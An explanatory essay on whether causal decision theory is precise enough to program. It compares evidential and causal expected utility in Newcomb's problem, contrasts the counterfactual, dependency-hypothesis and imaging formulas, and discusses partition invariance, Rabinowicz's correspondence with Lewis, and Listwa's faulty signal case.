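# Is causal decision theory precise enough to implement as an algorithm?

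## What would it take to turn causal decision theory into a program?

Causal decision theory is a philosophical theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome. Its main rival is evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by ordinary conditional probability. The two theories imply the same choice when an act is correlated only with things it causes, but differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause.

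Between 1972 and 1981, several philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, expressed causal decision theory in formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory now prevails among theorists who distinguish it from evidential decision theory. Some critics doubt that the formulas are complete enough to program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, claim that the two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an idealised decision procedure for artificial systems to approximate. Part of the wider complaint is that the causal formulas leave some parts unspecified, which a programmer would have to guess.

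Decision theorists break a choice down into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. A state is a way the outside circumstances might be, and an act together with a state fixes an outcome, which has to include everything the agent cares about. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example in which someone finds a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. If she eats it, she will end up satisfied or dead, depending on which it is. If she leaves it, she will end up hungry.

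The calculation also needs a credence for each state, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much the agent wants it. Suppose she has credence 0.8 that the mushroom is harmless, and assigns utility +1 to satisfaction, −1 to hunger and −100 to death. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her credence in the state that leads to it. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it alone has an expected utility of −1, so she should leave it alone.

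This recipe goes wrong when the act affects the state. Take a student who would rather not study and who treats "I pass" and "I fail" as her two states. In Schwarz's numbers, passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, while failing is worth −8 and −2. Not studying comes out 4 ahead if she passes and 6 ahead if she fails, so no fixed pair of credences could ever favour studying. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass. If her credence in passing is 0.9 supposing she studies and 0.2 supposing she does not, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6. The weights have to vary with the act:

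EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A & S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A & S₂) + …

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what "if" means in P(S if A). Evidential decision theorists read P(S if A) as the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). Causal decision theorists object that P(S | A) mixes A's influence on S with the evidence A provides about S. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Causal decision theorists therefore want a causal probability that reflects only what the act would do.

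### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor guessed which the agent would do, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

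Writers pick different figures for the predictor's skill. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper that proposes a rival to both theories, make her right 99% of the time, and Schwarz uses 95%. Let her be right 90% of the time here, whichever act the agent goes on to choose. Let the agent start with credence 0.5 in each act and value money in proportion to its amount. That leaves four possible worlds:

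| Act | Prediction | Opaque box | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full | 0.45 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Empty | 0.05 | $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | Full | 0.05 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | 0.45 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist asks how likely the opaque box is to be full given that the agent one-boxes. The one-boxing worlds have a total credence of 0.5, and the world with the full box makes up 0.45 of it, so the answer is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Given two-boxing, the same division yields 0.1. The evidential values are therefore:

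- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

A causal decision theorist points out that the predictor has come and gone. Nothing the agent does now will put money into the box or take it out. So the probability that the box is full is the same under either act, and it equals the agent's overall credence that the box is full, 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The causal values are:

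- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000, the contents of the clear box, whatever probability replaces the 0.5, as long as it is the same for both acts.

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which answer is right. One-boxers observe that people who take one box nearly always leave richer. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky in the boxes they faced, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both, whatever she saw. How each side got its numbers matters more for the question of precision. The evidential theorist got them by dividing figures in the table, while the causal theorist relied on facts from the story that the table leaves out, namely that the predictor acted first and that the money does not change afterwards.

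Suppose instead that there is no predictor. A clerk hears the agent announce a choice and only then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. He follows the same instructions as the predictor did, but gets them wrong one time in ten. The table stays the same except for one column heading, but the causal value of one-boxing is now $900,000 and that of two-boxing $101,000, because announcing one-boxing would usually get the box filled. A program that takes in only the credences and payoffs of these four worlds would receive the same input in both stories, yet would have to give different answers. It also needs either a separate record of what causes what or a finer list of worlds that specifies the causal facts. Schwarz makes the general point that there is no simple way to analyse causal probabilities in terms of the agent's credences in the act, the outcome and their logical combinations.

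### The two-programmer test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives logicians' settled definition of a mechanical method. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, and anyone who follows them without error gets the desired result in a finite number of steps. To run as a program, a decision theory therefore needs a defined type of input, a step-by-step rule, and an output for every input of that type.

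One way to test whether a statement of causal decision theory is precise enough to implement is to have two competent programmers implement it independently, then run their programs on the same input. If the outputs can differ even though neither programmer has made a mistake, the statement left something unspecified. Ties are not a problem, because the theory permits either act when two are equally good, and each program can return the full list of best acts.

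Evidential decision theory does well on this test, though even it needs an added rule. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as a function that takes a probability distribution and the agent's observations, computes the conditional expected utility of each act, and returns the act with the highest. They remark that a person could follow the equation as an algorithm or a machine could run it. But if the agent is certain that it will not two-box, P(two-box) is 0, and the conditional probability requires a division by zero. One programmer might skip the act and another might let the program crash. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the program ignores acts of probability 0, which settles what it does but leaves open whether ignoring them is the right choice.

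They also assume a finite set of acts, and utilities bounded so that the sum is always finite. The bound matters because, with infinitely many outcomes and unbounded utilities, the total can depend on the order of addition, which is arbitrary. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover showed this in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes. These gaps are real, but each can be closed by adding a line of text.

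The same test can be applied to the simplest causal recipe, which is to list the states, weight the payoff in each by its plain credence, and add up. The first programmer uses the states "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Each has credence 0.5, so her program returns the causal values above, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. The second uses "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which are also exclusive and exhaustive and have credences 0.9 and 0.1. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. His program returns $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so it gives the evidential answer, to take one box, even though he followed the same causal recipe.

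A causal decision theorist will object, fairly, that the second programmer's states aren't allowed. States must be causally independent of the acts, and once the prediction has been made, whether it is right depends on what the agent does. Schwarz uses this requirement to define the two theories: the recipe yields evidential expected utility if states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal expected utility if they must be causally independent. The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, so the second programmer's states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and he got the evidential figures. Causal independence is harder to program. A program can check probabilistic independence by comparing two numbers it already has, but to check causal independence it needs information about causes and a rule for interpreting that information,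 and the recipe supplies neither.

### Rule, model and situation

Two programmers implementing causal decision theory can disagree about the rule, the model they feed to it, or how to turn a description of a situation into a model. These are separate questions, and critics and defenders of the theory often have different ones in mind.

The part of the rule most likely to be imprecise is the causal reading of P(S if A). Schwarz notes that there are many proposals for defining causal decision theory and that they may not be equivalent. One of them is imaging, which moves the credence of each possible world to the world or worlds that would be actual if the agent did the act. If two proposals yield different numbers for the same model, then "maximise causal expected utility" describes more than one algorithm, and a programmer has to choose between them.

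Yudkowsky and Soares give a rule for causal decision theory that looks exact. It takes as input a probability distribution, the observations, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They acknowledge some debate about how to represent causal structure, and they leave aside how to construct the graph from observation and experiment. Two programmers could therefore draw different graphs from the same data and get different answers, even if the rule itself is exact.

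It seems acceptable for causal decision theory to take the causal graph as an input, as long as we can tell whether the graph is correct without first asking what the theory ought to recommend. I wouldn't expect a sorting algorithm to determine which list to sort, and evidential decision theory doesn't specify where its probabilities come from either. But if "the right graph for Newcomb's problem" just meant "the graph on which two-boxing wins", the theory would still be imprecise, because we would need to know what it ought to recommend before we could choose the graph.

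Turning a situation into a model is the easiest step to overlook, because writers of examples do it before the example starts. Nate Soares's essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* sets out a causal procedure in five steps and illustrates it with a fortune teller who can read a person's destiny in their palm. The program must decide whether to have surgery to get a luckier palm. In his version, a good destiny pays $100 and a bad one $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. The program sets the surgery variable to "yes" and gets an average of $45, sets it to "no" and gets $55, and declines the surgery. This arithmetic is simple, but it covers only the last two steps. The first three are to identify the action node, the available acts, and the payoff node, and Soares can do them at once because he drew the diagram himself. Some critics say that even the first step is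 a problem, because an act has no obvious place in a physical model that contains the agent.

One might answer that modelling is the user's job. The student who took passing and failing as her states made a modelling error, and we do not usually blame decision theory for it. But according to the review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one use of decision theory is to assess whether an agent has formulated the problem as he should, which includes identifying all the available acts and correctly judging how acts relate to outcomes. Someone who wants the theory to assess this cannot also leave modelling entirely to the user.

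Whether causal decision theory is precise enough to implement is a separate question from how fast it would run. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, storing its credences takes a number for each of 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, which is over a quadrillion, and storing its utilities takes as many again. Computing with such a table would take a very long time, but two programmers who applied the evidential formula to it would be computing the same answer. Computer scientists handle computations this large by approximating, which presupposes a definite quantity to approximate, so neither approximation nor faster hardware helps if the rule itself leaves that quantity open.

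### A standard or a procedure

Some defenders of causal decision theory would reject the request for a program because they see the theory as a standard for judging decisions, which need not describe how anyone reaches them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theory says that one can treat maximising expected utility as a procedure for making a decision or as a standard for evaluating one, even after it has been made. Schwarz takes the second view of expected utility theory in general. The principle specifies which acts an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, but not the mental process behind the choice, so an agent can satisfy it by choosing the right act from habit or instinct.

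There is a good argument for this reading. Calculating is itself an act, and it takes time and effort. If an agent can turn left or right, then computing which turn is better and taking it is a third option. Usually at least one of the two turns, made without calculating, has a higher expected utility than this third option, so an agent who always calculated would regularly violate the principle it was trying to apply.

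The standard may even favour a procedure that gives different answers from its own. If an agent could choose its disposition the day before the prediction, that choice would influence what the predictor does. On the numbers above, becoming a reliable one-boxer has a causal value of $900,000, and becoming a reliable two-boxer has one of $101,000. So a causal decision theorist can recommend acquiring a habit of one-boxing and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a flaw that agents following the theory should stop using it for future problems of this kind, but they report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence. Either way, the claim that agents should choose the acts causal decision theory favours is separate from the claim that engineers should build agents that run it.

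I think the distinction answers complaints that the theory takes too much computation, but it does much less to answer complaints that the theory is vague. Anyone who can apply a standard to every option already has a procedure, even if a slow one, because they can grade all the acts and choose the one with the highest grade. The test also works with two judges in place of the programmers. Both judges consider the same agent, with the same beliefs and options, and decide whether the act it chose was rational. If they can disagree without either having misread the theory, then the standard is incomplete in the same way the program would have been.

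A defender does gain permission to leave some cases open. A program must return something for every input it accepts, but a standard can be useful without settling odd cases, as "reasonable care" is in court. How much this helps depends on which cases are open. Newcomb's problem can hardly be one of them, because causal decision theorists built their formulas to deliver two-boxing there. At a minimum, then, the theory needs a rule that can work from a description of the boxes and the predictor to 0.5 for both acts, and to 0.9 and 0.1 when a clerk fills the box after the choice.

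## Do the standard formulas say the same thing?

In Newcomb's problem, the causal probability must stay at 0.5 whichever act the agent supposes, and causal decision theorists have written three kinds of formula that give this result. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper use the agent's credences in counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if something were the case. Lewis and Skyrms average over hypotheses about what depends on the act. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce move credence from one possible world to another. Lewis regarded the differences as minor. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the formulas yield the same numbers under certain assumptions. If one of those assumptions fails, two programmers who correctly implement different standard formulas can get different answers.

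### Credences in counterfactuals

The oldest formula goes back to a letter that Stalnaker sent Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it in 1978. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, O would result". On Stalnaker's account, this is true if O holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. The expected utility of an act is then

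EU₁(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × U(O)

Here Σ is the sum over all possible outcomes O, P(A □→ O) is the agent's credence that A would result in O, and U(O) is the utility of O.

In Newcomb's problem, "if I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true in exactly the worlds where the box is full, because taking one box would not change what is in it. The agent therefore has credence 0.5 in this counterfactual, and EU₁ is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. In the case of the clerk, who fills the box only after hearing the choice, the agent has credence 0.9 in the same counterfactual, so EU₁ for one-boxing is $900,000.

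### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's formula, published in 1981, builds the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, but the agent usually doesn't know which. Lewis averages over them:

EU₂(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

K ranges over the dependency hypotheses, and P(K) is the agent's credence in each. Since K can leave some things to chance, A & K may cover many possible worlds, so U(A & K) is itself an average of the utilities of those worlds, with each world w weighted by the ordinary conditional credence P(w | A & K). Any evidence A provides about which hypothesis is true still doesn't affect the calculation, because the formula weights the hypotheses by P(K) rather than P(K | A).

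Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. On one, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On the other, the amounts are $0 and $1,000. The agent has credence 0.5 in each, and EU₂ matches EU₁. In the story with the clerk, a single hypothesis is enough. On it, the box would have a 90% chance of being full if the agent announced one-boxing and a 10% chance if it announced two-boxing. This gives the correct values, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

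Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, gives a medical example in which the hypotheses leave more of the outcome to chance. A smoker believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. He values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000. On Armendt's figures, smoking has an evidential value of about −738 and refraining about −260, because smoking is a sign of the gene. But if he has the gene, smoking is worth about −843 and refraining −845, and if he does not, they are worth −153 and −155. Smoking is slightly better under both hypotheses, so EU₂ favours it whatever his credence in having the gene.

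Skyrms uses the same weighted sum but defines K as a maximally specific description of the factors that are outside the agent's influence and causally relevant to the results of its acts. He wanted to avoid counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous, but Gallow points out that he accepted the counterfactual formulas once he had analysed their counterfactuals in terms of chance.

Skyrms's hypotheses may be more detailed than Lewis's, but this need not change the result. Gallow proves that splitting a partition's hypotheses into more detailed ones leaves EU₂ unchanged, provided that each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances and the agent's credences match those chances.

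"Outside the agent's influence" is a harder condition to program than it looks. Gallow describes a choice between giving a pair of photons matching polarisations and giving them opposite ones before they reach a polarising filter. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing under either option, so the agent has no influence over whether the first photon passes or over whether the second does. But the agent does influence whether both pass, because the chance of that is 41% if their polarisations match and 9% if they are opposite.

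Suppose the agent wins $100 if both photons pass. A programmer might check the photons separately, find that the agent can't influence either one, and combine their outcomes into states such as "both pass" and "only the first passes". Each state settles whether the agent wins, so the program would rate the two options as equal, although they are worth $41 and $9. Skyrms can reply that the whole of K has to be outside the agent's influence, which rules out these states. The programmer would still need a way to test whole hypotheses, because testing their parts is not enough.

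Armendt reports a related objection from Ellery Eells, who thought that choosing the right K takes a subtler understanding of causation than a useful decision theory should require. Armendt agrees that the choice takes care, but replies that K only has to be right for the agent's own beliefs and preferences. He gives sufficient conditions for a suitable K in terms of what the agent prefers under various suppositions. An agent who is unsure what causes what can include rival causal hypotheses in K. The smoker, for instance, could add one on which cigarettes do cause cancer. This seems a fair defense of the theory, but a program that followed it would need the agent's preferences under those suppositions as input, as well as credences and payoffs.

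### Imaging

Sobel and Joyce use imaging to suppose that an agent does an act. Imaging moves each world's credence to the world or worlds that would be actual if the agent did that act. An imaging function specifies where the credence goes.

Formally, an imaging function I takes a world v and an act A and returns a probability distribution over worlds. Write I(v, A, w) for the share of v's credence that goes to world w. The shares cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and only worlds where the agent does A can receive any. The agent's credences imaged on A are then

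Pᴬ(w) = Σ P(v) × I(v, A, w)

where v runs through all the worlds. The expected utility of the act is the average utility of the worlds under these new credences:

EU₃(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × U(w)

In Newcomb's problem, the natural imaging function leaves the contents of the opaque box alone and changes only the act. The table compares the result with ordinary conditioning:

| World | Initial credence | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
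|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One-box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the two-boxing worlds and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the 0.45 from "two-box, empty" to "one-box, empty", because the box would still have been empty if the agent had one-boxed. Imaging therefore gives an EU₃ of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

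Imaging also avoids the division by zero that troubles the evidential formula. To evaluate two-boxing, it moves the credence of the one-boxing worlds to two-boxing worlds, whatever credence those had before. Lewis's formula doesn't avoid the problem. If an agent is certain that it will one-box, the conditional credences P(w | two-box & K) are undefined, so Lewis has to assume that the agent is never absolutely certain that A & K is false. Gallow treats any number divided by zero as zero to simplify his proofs, but a programmer who copied this convention would make the agent assign two-boxing a value of zero.

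### When the three formulas agree

In Newcomb's problem, it is natural to assume that each act would have one particular result, even if the agent doesn't know what it is. Gallow uses the term "counterfactual determinacy" for the general assumption that, in every possible world, each available act would have a particular outcome. Given this assumption, each dependency hypothesis can be a list of the acts and their outcomes.

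EU₁ and EU₂ then match, as long as each outcome consists of an act and a state and settles everything the agent cares about. This is because the agent's credence that A would lead to O is the sum of its credences in all the lists on which A leads to O. So we can add up the utilities outcome by outcome, as Stalnaker does, or list by list, as Lewis does.

Gallow shows what happens without determinacy by means of a terrible bet. The agent pays $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it will lose either $99 or $100. Suppose the coin is truly chancy, and there is no fact about how it would land if the agent took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" is false, and so is "if I took the bet, I would lose $100". An agent who knows this has credence 0 in both, and

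EU₁(bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0

Declining the bet is also worth $0, so the formula permits an agent to take a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

The other two formulas handle the bet easily. Lewis can use a hypothesis on which taking the bet would give each result a 50% chance, and Sobel can divide the credence of each world equally between a heads world and a tails world. Either way, the bet is worth −$99.50.

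Someone who accepts counterfactual determinacy can defend EU₁ by saying that there is a fact about how the coin would land, and that the agent has credence 0.5 in each possibility. The truth of "it would land heads or it would land tails" isn't enough for this defense, because Gallow notes that on some theories of counterfactuals a statement like this can be true even though neither half is. Both halves would then still get credence 0, and the bet would still be worth nothing.

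Lewis rejected counterfactual determinacy, but he assumed there is always a fact about what the chances would be. He admitted misgivings about this assumption, and Gallow suggests he worried that the chances themselves might be indeterminate. On Lewis's view, each dependency hypothesis consists of counterfactuals that specify, for every act, the chances of the relevant states if the agent did it.

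Joyce thinks the actual facts sometimes don't determine the chance an event would have. For example, he says they don't support any particular number for the chance that a child you never have would grow up to be a dentist. He therefore puts only bounds on the imaged credence Pᴬ(C) that an event C would happen if A were true. This credence must be at least the agent's expectation of the chance C would have, and at most 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance C would have of not happening.

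These bounds can be far apart. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that doing A would give C a 50% chance, and credence 0.4 that there is no fact about what the chance would be. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If A is buying a $50 ticket that pays $100 if C happens, one programmer could choose 0.4 and have the agent refuse, while another could choose 0.6 and have it buy. Gallow's recipe always stays within the bounds, but other recipes would too. If the chances are determinate, the bounds are equal and there is only one value to choose.

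EU₂ and EU₃ agree if the chances are determinate in this way, the imaging function distributes each world's credence according to the chances that would obtain there, and the agent has no inadmissible evidence. Inadmissible evidence is information about how a chance process turns out, beyond its chances, such as a reliable prophecy that the coin will land heads. Without such evidence, an agent who knows that A would give an outcome a 50% chance should have credence 0.5 in that outcome conditional on doing A. So Lewis's conditional credences inside each hypothesis match Sobel's chances.

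If counterfactual determinacy also holds and the outcomes are suitable, all three formulas agree. A programmer therefore doesn't have to choose between them for ordinary decisions, provided the counterfactuals, hypotheses and imaging function all encode the same causal facts.

### Rabinowicz's dispute with Lewis

Whether Lewis's and Sobel's theories agree has been disputed since the early 1980s. In *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), Wlodek Rabinowicz recounts a correspondence with Lewis that began when Rabinowicz wrote a paper arguing that the two theories differ more than Lewis thought.

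Rabinowicz compares Sobel's and Lewis's formulas by writing both in the imaging format. Sobel's imaging function gives the chance, in world v, that world w would be actual if the agent did A. Sobel calls these chances tendencies. Lewis's formula effectively uses an imaging function that divides the agent's credence in v among the worlds where the agent does A and v's dependency hypothesis is true, in proportion to how likely the agent thinks each of those worlds is. Lewis's claim that the theories agree therefore means that Sobel's chances match the agent's credences conditional on A and v's dependency hypothesis.

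Rabinowicz first objected that a complete statement of tendencies is more detailed than a dependency hypothesis, since it also covers things the agent doesn't care about. Lewis answered that the extra detail doesn't change any expected utility, and Rabinowicz agreed. Rabinowicz also objected that a tendency can be well defined where Lewis's conditional credence is not. If no world with certain tendencies contains the act A, we can still ask what would have happened had the agent done A, but Lewis would have to condition on an impossible proposition.

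Lewis could try to rule this out by requiring every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every act. But Rabinowicz proves that this requirement brings back the determinacy Lewis rejected if tendencies are *centred*, which means that supposing A moves no credence away from a world where the agent already does A. For any world v and act A, Lewis's requirement guarantees that there is a world u with the same tendencies as v where the agent does A. By centring, u's credence stays entirely at u when we suppose A. Since v has the same tendencies, all its credence must go to u as well. So there is exactly one way things would go if the agent did A in v.

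Lewis replied that tendencies, unlike his counterfactuals, are not centred. If a fair coin is about to be tossed and will land heads, he was willing to say that it would land heads if tossed, but he insisted that the chance of heads was still 50%. Rabinowicz was not satisfied, because Sobel thought one could reasonably hold that tendencies are centred but not fully determinate, and that view is incoherent on Lewis's reduction.

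Rabinowicz prefers to calculate with centred chances. He suggests defining a centred chance as the value that the ordinary chance settles on once all the relevant events have happened. If the agent takes the bet and the coin lands tails, the centred chance of losing was 1, even though the ordinary chance was 50%. He admits that this definition fails for an infinite series of tosses that never lands heads. At every stage, the ordinary chance of at least one later head is still 1, but the centred chance of a head should be 0.

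In ordinary cases the choice makes no difference to what a program would recommend. Suppose the agent offered the $100 bet has credence 0.5 that it will accept. With centred chances, the bet is worth −$99 in worlds where the agent accepts and the coin lands heads, −$100 where it accepts and the coin lands tails, and −$99.50 where it declines. Weighted by their credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, these values average −$99.50, the same as with ordinary chances.

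The results can differ if the agent thinks it has inside information about the coin. Rabinowicz originally claimed that Lewis and Sobel give conflicting advice in such cases. Lewis told him that he had no firm view about them and did not intend his theory to cover them, and Rabinowicz accepted this. But then a program implementing Lewis's theory would have to check for foreknowledge and refuse to answer if it found any, whereas a program implementing Sobel's could return a number.

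### The Faulty Signal Problem

Listwa's *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018) describes a case that involves no chance or foreknowledge, but where Lewis's formula still returns no answer. Bill has a remote control that has two buttons, A and B, and sends a signal back in time. If the remote is working, pressing A sends the A-signal. If it has short-circuited, pressing either button sends the B-signal.

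Three possible worlds matter:

- In u, Bill presses A, the remote works, and it sends the A-signal.
- In w, Bill presses B, the remote has short-circuited, and it sends the B-signal.
- In x, Bill presses A, the remote has short-circuited, and it sends the B-signal.

According to Listwa, the counterfactuals that link these worlds are asymmetric. If Bill had pressed B in u, the remote would have short-circuited, and w would have been actual. But if he had pressed A in w, the remote would still have been faulty, so x, not u, would have been actual.

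Listwa treats a dependency hypothesis as a set of worlds that image alike, meaning that each act would lead to the same world from all of them. The worlds w and x image alike because, from either one, pressing A would lead to x and pressing B would lead to w. The world u belongs to a different hypothesis, K₁, because pressing A there leads to u.

Now suppose K₁ also contained a world where Bill presses B. That world would image like u, so pressing B would lead from it to w. But Bill already presses B there, and no world is more similar to that world than itself, so that world would have to be w. This is impossible because w does not image like u. K₁ therefore contains no world where Bill presses B, so U(B & K₁) is undefined, and so is the sum meant to give the expected utility of pressing B.

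Under Sobel's formula, Bill should press A. Suppose he has credence 0.5 in u and 0.25 in each of w and x, and values the A-signal at 10 and the B-signal at 0. Imaging on A leaves u's credence at 0.5 and puts the rest on x, so pressing A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Imaging on B puts all the credence on w, so pressing B is worth 0.

The usual fixes for undefined conditional credences don't help Lewis here. He can't ask Bill to be more open-minded and give some credence to pressing B in K₁, because K₁ contains no possible world where Bill presses B. Dividing the hypotheses more finely won't add one. Listwa also considers theories that take conditional probability as basic, which allow an agent to condition on some propositions of probability 0. These theories are meant for possibilities that happen to have no credence, and he sees no sense in conditioning on something that could not be true.

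Lewis might instead deny that K₁ is a dependency hypothesis. Gallow reads him as requiring every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act, and Lewis also held that which hypothesis is true does not depend on the agent's choice. In Bill's case it does, since if he pressed B, the other hypothesis would be true instead of K₁. But dropping K₁ leaves half of Bill's credence out of the sum, so Lewis would need either a different partition or a reason to reject Listwa's counterfactuals.

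The second option has some appeal, because Listwa stipulates the counterfactuals and doesn't derive them from a general account of similarity between worlds. He does argue for one of them. He says the remote wouldn't have been fine if Bill had pressed A in w, because a working remote would require changing a part of the world that pressing A doesn't affect. Lewis couldn't dismiss the story just because it involves backward causation, since he accepted that such causation is possible. Few engineers will need to handle cases like this, but it shows that Lewis's formula and Sobel's accept different inputs even when chance plays no role.

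### How to divide up the states

Lewis's restriction to dependency hypotheses was a response to a problem with the simplest causal recipe, which adds up P(S) × U(A & S) over any set of states that are exclusive and exhaustive. The answer depends on which states the programmer chooses. A formula whose results don't vary in this way is partition-invariant. The simple recipe gives three different answers to Newcomb's problem:

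| States | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one-boxing, or two-boxing | $500,000 | $501,000 | Take both boxes |
| Predictor right, or wrong | $900,000 | $101,000 | Take one box |
| Amount of money the agent ends up with | $500,500 | $500,500 | Either |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lewis with observing that if each state already determines how good the outcome is, every act gets the same expected utility. The last row is an example. Here a programmer has scored each state by the amount of money it specifies, regardless of the act, so the average is $500,500 for both acts.

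Lewis solves the problem by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. This excludes "the predictor is right" and restores two-boxing, but the program must then be able to identify dependency hypotheses.

Another solution replaces the plain credence P(S) with P(A □→ S). If the agent one-boxed, the prediction would be right if and only if the predictor had expected one-boxing, which has probability 0.5. So even with "right" and "wrong" as the states, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000.

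That change alone doesn't make the formula fully invariant. Suppose a programmer uses just one state, "the boxes are on the table", which is true whatever the agent does. Its causal probability is 1 for both acts, so the formula reduces to U(A & S). If she follows Lewis and calculates this utility with ordinary conditional credences, it equals the act's evidential value, even though the causal probabilities are correct. Her program then returns $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

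Sobel and Joyce fix the utilities as well. Sobel starts with the most detailed partition, in which every possible world is its own state, and looks for less detailed calculations that give the same result. He proves that, under his assumptions, an act's expected utility equals the sum of P(S) × U(A given S) for any partition. "A given S" differs from "A and S" in taking the state as a fact and the act as something the agent might bring about. Paul Weirich, who also uses the phrase, gives the example of someone considering a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri. The bettor asks what would happen if he made the bet, given that the capital is in fact St. Louis.

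We can calculate U(A given S) by conditioning on S first and then imaging on A. Given that the predictor is right, the agent is equally likely to be in the world where it one-boxes and the box is full or the world where it two-boxes and the box is empty. If it one-boxed, it would get $1,000,000 in the first world and nothing in the second. So one-boxing is worth $500,000 given "right", not $1,000,000, and it is also worth $500,000 given "wrong". The total is 0.9 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $500,000.

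Joyce reverses the order. He images on A first and then conditions on S, so the utility of an act in a state is the average of U(w) weighted by Pᴬ(w | S). The full formula is

EU₃(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) × Σ Pᴬ(w | S) × U(w)

where the first sum runs through the states and the second through the worlds. It is easy to see why the choice of states doesn't matter. Multiplying Pᴬ(S) by Pᴬ(w | S) gives Pᴬ(w) for each world w in S, so the states cancel out and leave the original imaging formula. A programmer who uses the single state "the boxes are on the table" now gets $500,000 and $501,000, like everyone else.

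### Does invariance only hide the partition?

A commenter in the forum discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* suspects that this is "just a cosmetic difference". On this view, causal decision theory needs a partition that separates what the act affects from what it doesn't. Lewis's formula requires the programmer to choose this partition explicitly. With a formula that uses causal probabilities, she can use any states, but only because she already made the same choice when she assigned those probabilities.

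The commenter supports this by sketching how to translate between the two. To get causal probabilities from a partition, the commenter takes an event's probability given the act and each member X, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the plain credences P(X). To get a partition from causal probabilities, the commenter calls an event unaffected if its causal probability under every act equals its plain credence. Each member of the partition then specifies which unaffected events occur. The commenter says the sketch works for Newcomb's problem but has no general proof.

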